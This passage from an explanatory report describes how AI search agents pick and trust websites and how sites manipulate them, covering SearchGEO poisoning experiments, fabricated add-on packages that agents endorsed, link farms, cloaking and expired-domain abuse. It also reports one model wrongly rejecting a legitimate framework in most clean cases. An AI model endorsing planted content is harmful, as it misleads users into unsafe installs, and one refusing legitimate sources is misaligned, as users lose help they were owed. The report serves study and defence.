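# How websites manipulate AI agents into trusting them

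## How AI agents find websites and decide which to believe

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool such as web search, reads the result, and then calls another tool or writes its answer. People use agents to look up facts, compare products, and sometimes make bookings or install software. For these tasks the agent relies on websites, which almost anyone can publish, so it has to judge how far it can believe or use each one. This judgement is a *trust classification*. An agent may state it outright, but more often it shows only in what the agent opens, cites and repeats.

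Site operators want agents to trust their sites because an agent's recommendation can bring them customers or influence. Some try to earn that trust with better pages, while others imitate *trust signals*, the observable features of a site or page that a reader takes as evidence of its reliability, such as an institutional name or the agreement of several other sites. Operators used both methods on search engines long before agents existed. But a search engine gives the user a list of results to compare, whereas an agent tends to give one answer. Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)* that a user who sees a single authoritative-looking result produced by undisclosed optimisation is unlikely to notice manipulation.

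### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent which password manager to install. A password manager stores a person's logins, so a bad recommendation could expose all of them.

The agent first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, an Anthropic guide for developers, the company's model Claude searches when a request depends on information that changes, including facts about particular products, and answers from its training when the information is stable. The password manager question should therefore trigger a search. Without one, websites could affect the answer only through what the model had learned in training.

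Next, the model turns the question into its own searches, a step called query rewriting. Google calls its version query fan-out. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about new cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then send narrower queries. Saved memory can also affect the searches. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones in that city. The password manager search could likewise favor open-source software if the model remembers that the user likes it.

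In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied how AI agents turn questions into search queries. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about US home internet over 90 days, then repeated the questions through the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, which show the searches behind an answer. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question. It added the current year to 23% of them, and a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28%. The choice of brands depended heavily on the model's training. Brands that it recommended when it could not search went into the queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. So a famous password manager may have an advantage before the agent reads any pages. The size of the advantage will vary. Chen and Koudas tested small models, and when they asked about a second market, made up of little-known business-software vendors, ChatGPT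 added a brand to only 3% of its queries.

The queries run against a search index, a stored catalogue of pages collected by crawlers (programs that download the web). A site that blocks the crawler can drop out of the index. Spam filters can also keep a site from being found. Google says its AI features depend both on ranking systems that look for quality and on separate systems that block spam. An agent may also rely on a filter run by another company. OpenAI may pass searches from its business and university customers to Microsoft's Bing, and Microsoft's spam rules then limit what ChatGPT can find.

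The remaining pages come back as a ranked list. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information. Chen and Koudas could see the order but not the reasons for it. They found that ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. A page's rank correlated more strongly with how close it was in meaning to the query (0.20) than with shared keywords (0.08), but both correlations were weak, so most of the ranking must depend on signals that outsiders cannot observe.

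A page's Google ranking was a poor guide to whether ChatGPT or Gemini would use it. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites with some page there. More surprisingly, 93% of the pages that Gemini cited were also absent, even though Gemini searches through Google. This seems to conflict with Google's statement that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems. The statement covers the AI answers on Google's own search pages, while Chen and Koudas queried Gemini through its programming interface, which may partly explain the gap. They ruled out differences of time and place, and the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

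A developer who builds an agent can also restrict which sites it searches. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, and its sample request for a medical question allows sites such as the World Health Organization's and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. OpenAI applies no list unless the developer supplies one. Even then, some blocked sites may get through. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, an unconfirmed post by one developer on OpenAI's forum, reports that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests.

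The agent then reads the search results, but it may not see each page in full. For each result, the search tool returns an address, a title and a *snippet*, the short summary shown under a link on an ordinary results page. Sometimes it also returns the page's text, and the agent can open a page to read more. However, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 30% of the genuine results in its test collection offered only snippet-level content, because of paywalls and defences against automated copying. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes code to filter the results, and only what the code keeps as relevant reaches the model. Disguised advertising can pass this filter because it can be highly relevant to the request without being reliable.

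The model picks its evidence from this material and writes the answer. The order of the sources can still affect which ones it cites, at least for some models. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if the source came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

Finally, the agent may act, for example by giving the user a download link or, if it controls the computer, installing the software itself. When a user books a restaurant through ChatGPT, they pick a time and confirm the details, and ChatGPT may ask permission to share their name and email address, once or for all future bookings.

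### Where the classification happens

At six points in this sequence, someone or something effectively sorts websites into more and less trusted ones, but only some of these sorting steps produce an explicit label.

| Point | What it settles | Form of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Which searches the agent runs | Explicit text about the user; its effect on websites shows only in behaviour |
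| Spam filter of the index | Whether the agent can find the page at all | Explicit label inside the search company; the agent sees only an absence |
| Ranking | How early the page appears | Behaviour: a position that mixes relevance with reliability |
| Allow or block list | Which domains the search may include | Explicit label, which the developer writes |
| The model's own reading | Which pages it opens, cites and repeats | Mostly behaviour; now and then a stated reason |
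| The user's approval | Whether an action goes ahead | Explicit yes or no |

None of the explicit labels shows whether what a page says is true. A spam filter detects spamming tactics. A domain list admits or excludes a whole site, including both its honest pages and any *planted content*, which is text someone published there to steer an agent's answer. A user's approval covers a transaction, and a user can approve installing a password manager without checking the reviews that led the agent to suggest it, or even knowing which reviews those were. The model therefore has to judge for itself whether to believe a particular claim, and researchers can observe that judgment only through what the model does.

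### Retrieved, cited, used, endorsed, acted on

Studies of AI search measure different outcomes for a page, which are easy to confuse. A page is *retrieved* if the search tool returns it, *cited* if the answer links to it, and *used* if its wording or facts go into the answer, with or without a link. It is *endorsed* if the agent repeats a claim from it as the agent's own recommendation, and *acted on* if the agent or its user buys or installs something because of it. A password manager's website can be retrieved, cited and used without being endorsed, for example if the answer takes the price from it but recommends a rival.

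In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. Its brand mentions were not limited in this way. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand either.

Citation counts are hard to compare across studies. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, analysed a public dataset of 602 prompts and reported 16.35 citations per prompt for Perplexity, compared with 12.06 for Google and 6.88 for ChatGPT. But when Chen and Koudas called Perplexity's Sonar model through its programming interface, 96% of its answers had no citations. The two studies used different questions and perhaps different versions of the product. Citation counts also miss much of what a system reads. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), an audit of about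 14,000 real interactions, found that Perplexity visited around a dozen relevant sites and credited only a few.

To get at use, Zhang and colleagues rely on an influence score for each cited page:

influence = 0.20 · min(*r*/3, 1) + 0.15 · (1 − *p*) + 0.20 · *c* + 0.25 · *s* + 0.20 · (*b* + *t*)/2

Here *r* is the number of times the answer refers to the page, *p* is how far into the answer the first reference comes, and *c* is the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers. The other terms compare the wording of the answer and the page, with *s* measuring the similarity of their word frequencies, and *b* and *t* the overlap in two-word and three-word sequences. ChatGPT's few sources averaged 0.27 on this score, while Google's and Perplexity's both averaged 0.06. A system can cite a type of site often without drawing on it heavily. News sites appeared often among the sources but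 averaged 0.07, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedias.

However, the score only measures how much a page and an answer resemble each other, and both may be repeating something a third site published first. An answer that cites sixteen pages also has less room for each than one that cites seven. Zhang and colleagues claim no causal finding. Still, the separation seems right, and *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) also separates exposure, citation and influence on the answer.

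Chen and colleagues built a test system, SearchGEO, to measure how often AI agents endorse claims from manipulated pages. They put these pages at the top of real search results, and a second language model judges whether the agent's final answer recommends what the attacker wanted. The share of cases in which it does is the *attack success rate*. Because the experimenters place the pages themselves, this rate doesn't measure how often such pages would reach the results in the wild. A user's risk is roughly the probability of that happening multiplied by the attack success rate. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest overall rate of the 13 models, 31.4%, which would mean a risk of about 3% if one manipulated page in ten reached the results.

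An attack that fails to produce a recommendation can still move an answer towards the attacker's aim. Chen and colleagues also scored the size of this shift on a scale from 0 to 1. In their most elaborate attack, 15.0% of the answers that stopped short of a recommendation had shifted by at least 0.3.

In a smaller probe, agents had to advise on *skills*, add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, and endorsing one meant giving an install command. Two GPT models accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases when several fake sources agreed with each other. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 had resisted every attack in the main test, but it wrongly rejected OpenClaw, a real open-source agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no manipulation. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect good judgement about sources or a general readiness to refuse.

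### Optimisation and manipulation

*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) means changing a site or its surroundings so that search engines rank it higher. The industry analyst Danny Sullivan dated the phrase to 1997. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means making such changes so that AI systems cite or recommend the site in their answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. They rewrote pages to make them more visible in answers that a model composed from a given set of sources. Because the sources were already chosen, the study left out retrieval, which is a serious omission if Chen and Koudas are right. In their data, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citation counts between pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%.

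Marketers also use the term answer engine optimisation (AEO). Google (2026) treats much of the advice under both names as myth. Its guide for website owners, announced in May 2026, presents ordinary SEO as the foundation for Google's AI features too.

None of these terms separates honest work from deceit. A workable test is whether a change makes the page more reliable or only makes it look more reliable. If the maker of a password manager commissions an independent security audit and publishes the findings, human and machine readers have better grounds for trust, and any resulting rise in search results is optimisation. Displaying the seal of an audit that never took place is manipulation, because it gives the same signal without those grounds. Google's spam policy is based on purpose instead, and forbids mass-produced pages whose main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. An advantage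 of the reliability test is that an outsider can sometimes check whether an audit happened, while motives are harder to establish.

Some changes make a site easier for agents to read without making its claims more reliable or making them look more reliable. *From ranking to recommended*, a post by Conroy and Galilee for the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, advises site owners to serve agents a clean copy of their content in Markdown, a plain-text format without menus or layout code. An agent that struggled with the original page may use this copy instead. Google Search gives such copies no special treatment. The change is neutral only as long as the two versions match. Showing agents claims that human visitors never see is *cloaking*, the practice of serving automated visitors different content from what people get.

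## How spammers faked trust in web search, and how search engines responded

The earliest web search engines judged a page mainly by its words, which the page's owner could choose freely. When Brin and Page (1998) presented their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, many companies were already manipulating search results for profit. Brin and Page complained that site owners abused any text that visitors could not see, such as the descriptive tags in a page's code. To counter this, they ranked pages partly by the links from other pages, since a link often means that somebody found the page worth visiting.

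### PageRank and the link farm

PageRank is the score that Brin and Page calculated from those links. A page scores well if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. In the notation of later papers:

*r*(*p*) = α · Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*

The sum covers every page *q* that links to page *p*, ω(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. Brin and Page usually set the damping factor, α, to 0.85. Each page then divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives the same small fixed share, (1 − α)/*N*, even if nothing links to it. (Their formula leaves out the division by *N*, which makes every score *N* times larger but doesn't change the order.) Because the scores depend on each other, a program starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

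A site owner can't normally write links on other people's pages, which makes PageRank harder to fake than keywords. But the owner can create more pages, each of which gets the fixed share and can pass most of it on through a link. A *link farm* is a group of pages created for this purpose.

Suppose the web has only ten pages, three of them legitimate. A university's security page links to a magazine's review and to a reputable password manager, the review links to the password manager, and the password manager links back to the university. The other seven pages belong to a spammer and consist of a page for a fake password manager and six filler pages. Each filler page links to the fake, the fake links back to all six, and no links connect this farm with the legitimate pages. With α at 0.85, the fake password manager has a PageRank of 0.330 and the reputable one 0.119. Without links from the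 filler pages, the fake would have only its fixed share of 0.015, so the farm raises its score 22-fold without any links from outside.

A target page with *n* filler pages and no outside links scores (1 + α*n*)/((1 + α)*N*). The average page scores 1/*N*, so a hundred filler pages lift the target to about 46 times the average. Link farms were once expensive to build, but *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, reports that registering domains and renting servers had become so cheap that link farms were very common.

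### The first catalogue of web spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked with experts at a major search company to classify the tricks spammers were using. They defined spamming as deliberate action that gives a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. This is close to asking whether a change makes a page more reliable or only makes it look more reliable. By their definition, most search engine optimisers were spammers, because they raised rankings without improving the pages.

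Keyword stuffing exploited how search engines measured relevance. A common measure, TF-IDF, multiplies how often a word appears on a page by how rare the word is elsewhere. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain it, its rarity score is 10, and the page scores 2 for a search on "apple". Adding the word nine more times raises the score to about 3.8 without adding any information. Some spammers pasted whole dictionaries into their pages to match rare queries, where they had little competition. Others scattered keywords through copied news articles, which hid the repetition from filters.

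Spammers used links to fake importance. The ten-page example uses only pages the spammer owns, but spammers also placed links on other people's sites, for example in blog comments. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a subtler method called the honey pot. The spammer publishes useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that contain hidden links to spam. People link to the manuals in good faith, and their links make the spam look important too.

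Spammers also hid their work from human visitors, some by printing keywords in the same colour as the background. Others used cloaking, in which the server recognises a search engine's crawler by its network address or the name it gives, and sends it a different version of the page from the one visitors see. A search engine can respond by having its crawler identify itself as an ordinary browser. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina did not treat every such difference as deceit, because a few sites sent crawlers a copy without menus and advertisements, which helped the search engine index the useful text.

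Of three surveys from 2002 and 2003, two found that 6.9% and 8.1% of sampled pages were spam, and the third found that 18% of sampled sites were. From these figures, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that spam made up 10–15% of the web's content.

### TrustRank: start from pages that people have checked

PageRank gives every page a fixed share of score, including pages that nobody has vetted. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed giving that share only to pages that a human expert had approved. The method relies on what the paper calls approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since their writers have little reason to. If so, pages reachable through links from good pages are probably good too.

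The first step is to choose which pages the expert should check, since checking is slow. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours pages from which a reader can reach many others. The expert then labels each of these candidates good or bad. The good ones become the *seeds*, and they share a total score of 1 equally, while all other pages start at 0. Finally, the program repeats this calculation, usually about 20 times:

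**t** = α · **T** · **t** + (1 − α) · **d**

Here **t** is the list of trust scores and **d** the list of starting scores. **T** is a table of links, in which the entry for a link from page *q* to page *p* is 1/ω(*q*). The only change from PageRank is that **d** replaces the equal fixed shares. Trust weakens with distance from the seeds, because each step passes on only 85% of it. A page with many links also passes less trust through each one, on the theory that people choose a handful of links more carefully than they choose hundreds.

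Suppose the expert checks the university's page in the ten-page web and approves it as the only seed. In the first round, the university keeps 0.15 and passes 0.425 each to the magazine and the reputable password manager. In the second, the reputable password manager's link passes some trust back, which raises the university's score to 0.511. The scores settle at 0.452 for the university, 0.192 for the magazine and 0.356 for the reputable password manager. The fake password manager has the highest PageRank of all ten pages, but its trust score is exactly 0. Adding a thousand more filler pages would not change that, because they have no trust to pass on.

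Now suppose the spammer pays the magazine for a single link to the fake.

| Page | PageRank before | Trust before | PageRank after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (seed) | 0.116 | 0.452 | 0.068 | 0.309 |
| Magazine | 0.064 | 0.192 | 0.044 | 0.131 |
| Reputable password manager | 0.119 | 0.356 | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Fake password manager | 0.330 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.201 |
| Each of the six filler pages | 0.062 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

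The fake password manager now has more trust than the reputable one. Only 0.056 of the fake's 0.201 comes directly through the bought link. The rest comes from trust circulating within the farm. The fake passes trust to the filler pages, they pass it back, and 72% survives each round trip. A farm can't create trust, but this one multiplies whatever trust the spammer buys by 3.6. The honest pages lose trust because the magazine now sends half of its outgoing trust to a group of pages that never link back.

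One link matters far more in a web of ten pages than in the real web. If the magazine's page had a hundred links, each would carry less than 1% of its trust. But the example still shows a weakness in Brin and Page's 1998 suggestion that favouring chosen pages in this way could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". That holds only if the owners of the trusted pages, and of every page those pages link to, refuse to sell or give away links to bad sites.

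Gyöngyi and colleagues found the same weakness in an example web of seven pages. A bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, while one of the good pages scored 0.12. Another good page, which no other page linked to, scored 0. So a new, honest website can get the same score as an isolated spam farm.

They then tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. Seeds were hard to find because many of the most promising candidates were spam. Spammers had copied a well-known web directory, which gave their pages huge numbers of outgoing links. After filtering out sites that no major directory listed, the researchers examined 1,250 and kept only 178. They rejected spam and required each seed to be run by an identifiable organization, such as a government agency, a university or a company.

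For the evaluation, they ranked sites by PageRank, divided them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each group. Of the 748 sites they could classify, 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. When they ranked the sites by trust instead, the top five groups contained almost no spam, and the spam sites from the second-highest PageRank group moved down seven groups on average.

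TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. When the researchers counted every site in the top ten trust groups as good, they were right 86% of the time, but 82% of the whole sample was good. This cutoff also missed 45% of the good sites. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so the method could not tell which of them were good. One researcher judged the sample himself after learning from search engine experts how to recognise spam, and the paper acknowledges that this could bias the results. The evidence supports using TrustRank to keep spam out of the top results, but gives much less reason to treat a low trust score as a sign of dishonesty.

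### Borrowing a reputation

If trust flows from established sites, a spammer can try to take over such a site or publish on one. One way to take over a site is to buy its expired domain. When an owner stops paying for a web address, anyone can buy it, and old links from other sites keep pointing there. In the ten-page web, suppose the magazine closes and the spammer buys its address, then replaces its contents with one link to the fake password manager. If the university never removes its old link to the magazine, the fake's trust rises to 0.306, above the university's own 0.235, without the spammer having to persuade any editor.

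Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had already listed the trick of buying expired domains, and spammers kept using it on later search engines. The Hairpin, an independent website run by women, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, a Serbian DJ bought the domain and filled it with AI-generated articles. He kept some of the original articles but replaced the writers' names with those of men who had no other presence online. He told *Wired* that he wanted the domain for its authority and reputation. By March 2024, Google had removed the site from its index.

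That month, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three policies, including one against expired domain abuse. It prohibits buying an expired domain and repurposing it mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little or no value to users. Buying an old domain for a real new business remains acceptable. Practical Ecommerce, another trade publication, called Google's examples extreme, since they include a casino on a former school's domain and medical products on a former charity's. A domain is much harder to judge when its new owner covers roughly the same subject as the old one, but less well.

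In the second route, the owner keeps the respected site but an outside company publishes pages on part of it, such as a coupon section on a newspaper's website. Those pages benefit from the newspaper's standing. Google calls this *site reputation abuse*, and marketers call it parasite SEO. It works better the more a ranking system judges whole sites instead of single pages. TrustRank's test judged whole sites to save computing time, merging several billion pages into 31 million sites. Its evaluation left out 22 sites that hosted many people's personal pages, because no single label fitted their mixed contents.

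Google's first definition of site reputation abuse covered third-party pages that the host site published with little or no oversight, so a publisher could argue that its own editors had been involved. Google closed this gap in November 2024, when Search Engine Roundtable reported that the policy now applied even if the host took part in or supervised the content. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) tells offenders that moving the same pages to another established site may repeat the offence, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to. Identical text can be treated differently because the policy forbids using someone else's reputation to promote it.

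Google extended these rules to its AI answers in 2026. Sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results, but a page can mislead people until Google notices it.

### When untrustworthy sites buy the seal

Instead of relying on links, some websites buy and display a seal from a certification company, which is supposed to check them first. In the 2000s, the best-known seal for online privacy came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with this seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

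*Adverse selection* occurs when an offer attracts mostly the people or firms it was meant to screen out. An untrustworthy site has a strong reason to want a seal, and if the checks are weak, little stops it from getting one. Edelman used Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should raise a visitor's confidence. It should do so only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones:

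P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

To find out which sites were trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Of the 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 popular sites without one. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

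The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and also when he controlled for popularity and type of domain, so it did not come only from TRUSTe's members running more complicated websites. Weak enforcement may be a reason. TRUSTe had reportedly withdrawn two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a member to make changes.

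TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some screening, but not that the sites that passed were better than those that never applied. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could follow TRUSTe's privacy rules and still send its users hundreds of emails. Edelman argued, plausibly, that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even by his figures, about 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy.

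A seal's reputation can also outlast its quality. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it also counts less popular members. He judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is reliable only if sites did not change much. The trend fits his explanation that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites then profited from it while the public was slow to notice.

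A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. But BBBOnLine had issued just 631 seals and later closed to new applicants. TrustRank's 178 seeds were also few, since careful checks by people cover only a tiny part of the web.

### From search engines to AI agents

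A site that manipulates a search index's ranking or evades its spam filter may also reach AI agents that use the index. It is unclear how well search engines' old defences protect agents, because ChatGPT's results overlap little with Google's and OpenAI reveals little about its ranking.

Fake pages can mislead agents much as link farms misled search engines. PageRank could count a spammer's own links as independent recommendations, and a language model can count several fake pages as independent sources, as the two GPT models did with the fabricated add-on packages. TrustRank addressed the problem by tracing every recommendation back to a page that someone had checked. An agent that sees only a few extracts can't do this unless its search tool also shows how the sites are connected.

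Unlike the older systems, agents read for meaning. TF-IDF counts words regardless of what they mean, and PageRank and TrustRank ignore what a page claims. A language model can detect that a page is gibberish, or that its claims contradict another source. The crudest keyword stuffing should therefore work less well on an agent, but a fluent and specific lie may work better, because the model processes the argument as well as the keywords.

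An agent can also keep the user from seeing the alternatives. Brin and Page wrote that people would look at only the first few tens of search results, and *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper on the same method, put the usual number at about ten. But users could still skip any of those ten sites that looked wrong.

With a search engine, a person also had to open the site and decide to download something. An agent that controls the computer may install the fake password manager before its user has seen the website.

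## Which cues make a language model trust a website

PageRank and TrustRank judged a website by the pages that linked to it. A language model can instead often rate a site from its address alone, because its training text includes much of what people have written about well-known sites. Researchers study these judgements by asking models to rate sites or by observing which sources the models choose when the content is equally good. The choices are closer to what an AI agent does in a search, and they don't always match the ratings.

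### Asking a model for a rating

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites. (The models date from 2024 because Yang and Menczer later updated the paper.) Each model received only a site's domain name and had to return a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site. GPT-4o gave Reuters a score of 1.0, and the other eight models all scored it above 0.9.

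Yang and Menczer compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between the models and human experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site in their training text, and that different companies train on much of the same text. If so, asking a second model whether a site is credible is a weak check on the first model's answer.

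The models had much less information about small sites. Only 3,077 of the sites (41%) received ratings from all nine models, and missing ratings were more common for less popular sites. Among models from the same company, the larger ones declined to answer more often and the smaller ones tended to make more mistakes. A manual check of 200 sites found that some models rated a site they had failed to identify, and others confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org.

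Declining to rate an unknown site is better than guessing, but an agent can still use a site it hasn't rated. For example, a fake password manager's new website would probably get no rating rather than a bad one.

Seven of the nine models also showed a political bias, rating left-leaning outlets more generously than right-leaning ones relative to the experts' scores. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. An agent that remembers a user's politics and adapts to them might shift its trust in a similar way, although Yang and Menczer did not test a model with saved memory.

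*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could also read the page. Six models received the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and judged whether each site was reliable. The study compared their answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but did worse on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of these and GPT-4o mini 32%. All six models wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets most often. Loru and colleagues think this is because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so that ordinary conservative journalism resembles both.

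These figures look better than a correlation of 0.50 partly because they are based on a two-way choice between reliable and unreliable. On a second expert scale, from Media Bias/Fact Check, the models were often over 90% accurate for sites with low or high credibility. They disagreed more about medium-credibility sites, 75% of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. A model's rating is therefore more useful for identifying a low-credibility site than for choosing between two medium-credibility ones.

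Reading the homepage improved accuracy only a little. Loru and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models' judgements seem to come mostly from information they already had about each outlet's reputation. A new site has no reputation, so its own pages may count for more, but these results don't test this because they come from outlets that NewsGuard had already rated.

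The models also listed words from each homepage as the deciding factors in their ratings. "Local news" often appeared on the lists for reliable sites, and "deep state", "trump" and "biden" on those for unreliable ones. But a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of what caused that answer, so the lists don't prove that a site could improve its rating by adding "local news".

In a smaller test, Loru and colleagues built a team of agents from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and then judged each outlet's reliability from its homepage and up to two articles. Fifty people followed the same procedure. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually placed openness about ownership in their top three, whereas people rarely chose it and cared more about tone and professional writing. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that people judged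 reliable. The people's verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and the comparison covered only 27 Italian-language outlets, so this doesn't show that the agents were wrong. The ownership criterion is the result most relevant to manipulation, because a site writes its own ownership page.

### The same text under a different name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tests for source preference, a model's tendency to favour one source over another when their content is equally good. The researchers showed a model two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, varied their order, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. If a model keeps choosing the same outlet whatever the order, only the name can explain it. Similar tests used research papers labelled with the names of journals and conferences, and products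 labelled with the names of online shops.

The experiment covered 12 models, and most of the larger ones had clear and largely similar preferences. The smallest had the weakest preferences, which suggests that the effect grows with size. But most of the 12 are small, such as Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-4.1-Nano, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment can't show how far this trend continues in the much stronger models of 2026.

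Some of the models' preferences sensibly depended on the subject, not just on how famous the source was. In one test, a label from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer BestBuy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. But for papers in computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation.

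The models' preferences were less consistent when a source appeared under a different identity, such as a social media handle. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name. This fell to 53% with its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck, and to 51%, close to chance, with the address of its X page. The organisation's own web address did not cause this drop. The models generally connected two identities of a source if they looked alike. An impostor could exploit this by choosing a handle or address that resembles a trusted name, while models may not connect a genuine account with its owner's reputation if its handle is unusual.

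*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text also carry judgements about which news brands are credible. It warns that someone could exploit a source's identity to make dubious content seem credible or to suppress content, though it covers only eight outlets, mainly English-language.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the source names with credentials to test how models judge unfamiliar sources. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Their responses to other credentials were less consistent. Some models favoured outlets with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured fewer followers when asked directly but more when choosing between stories. Many models treated an outlet's age in years differently from its founding date, although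 both give the same information.

Khan and colleagues next tested the models on real articles from AllSides, a news aggregator that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event side by side. Each model had to choose one of the three articles for each of 3,855 events, and most models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, so right-leaning articles did better under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. How often an outlet's name appears alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text did not explain the preferences. Fox News ranked low even though it appeared with the phrase more often than the BBC, which ranked high.

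Telling a model not to favour any news source barely changed its choices and sometimes strengthened its preference. Instructions worked much better when they told the model what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to put price first.

### Source preference in live searches

In a real search, an agent that often picks Booking.com may trust the site more, or it may be finding better hotels there. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tried to separate these two explanations. They gave 12 agents 4,822 requests (1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers). Each agent wrote its own queries for a live search tool and received up to ten results. It could then select any number of them or search again. The agents saw each result's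 title, snippet and address but could not open the page. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, were newer than those Khan and colleagues had used. None was a Claude model.

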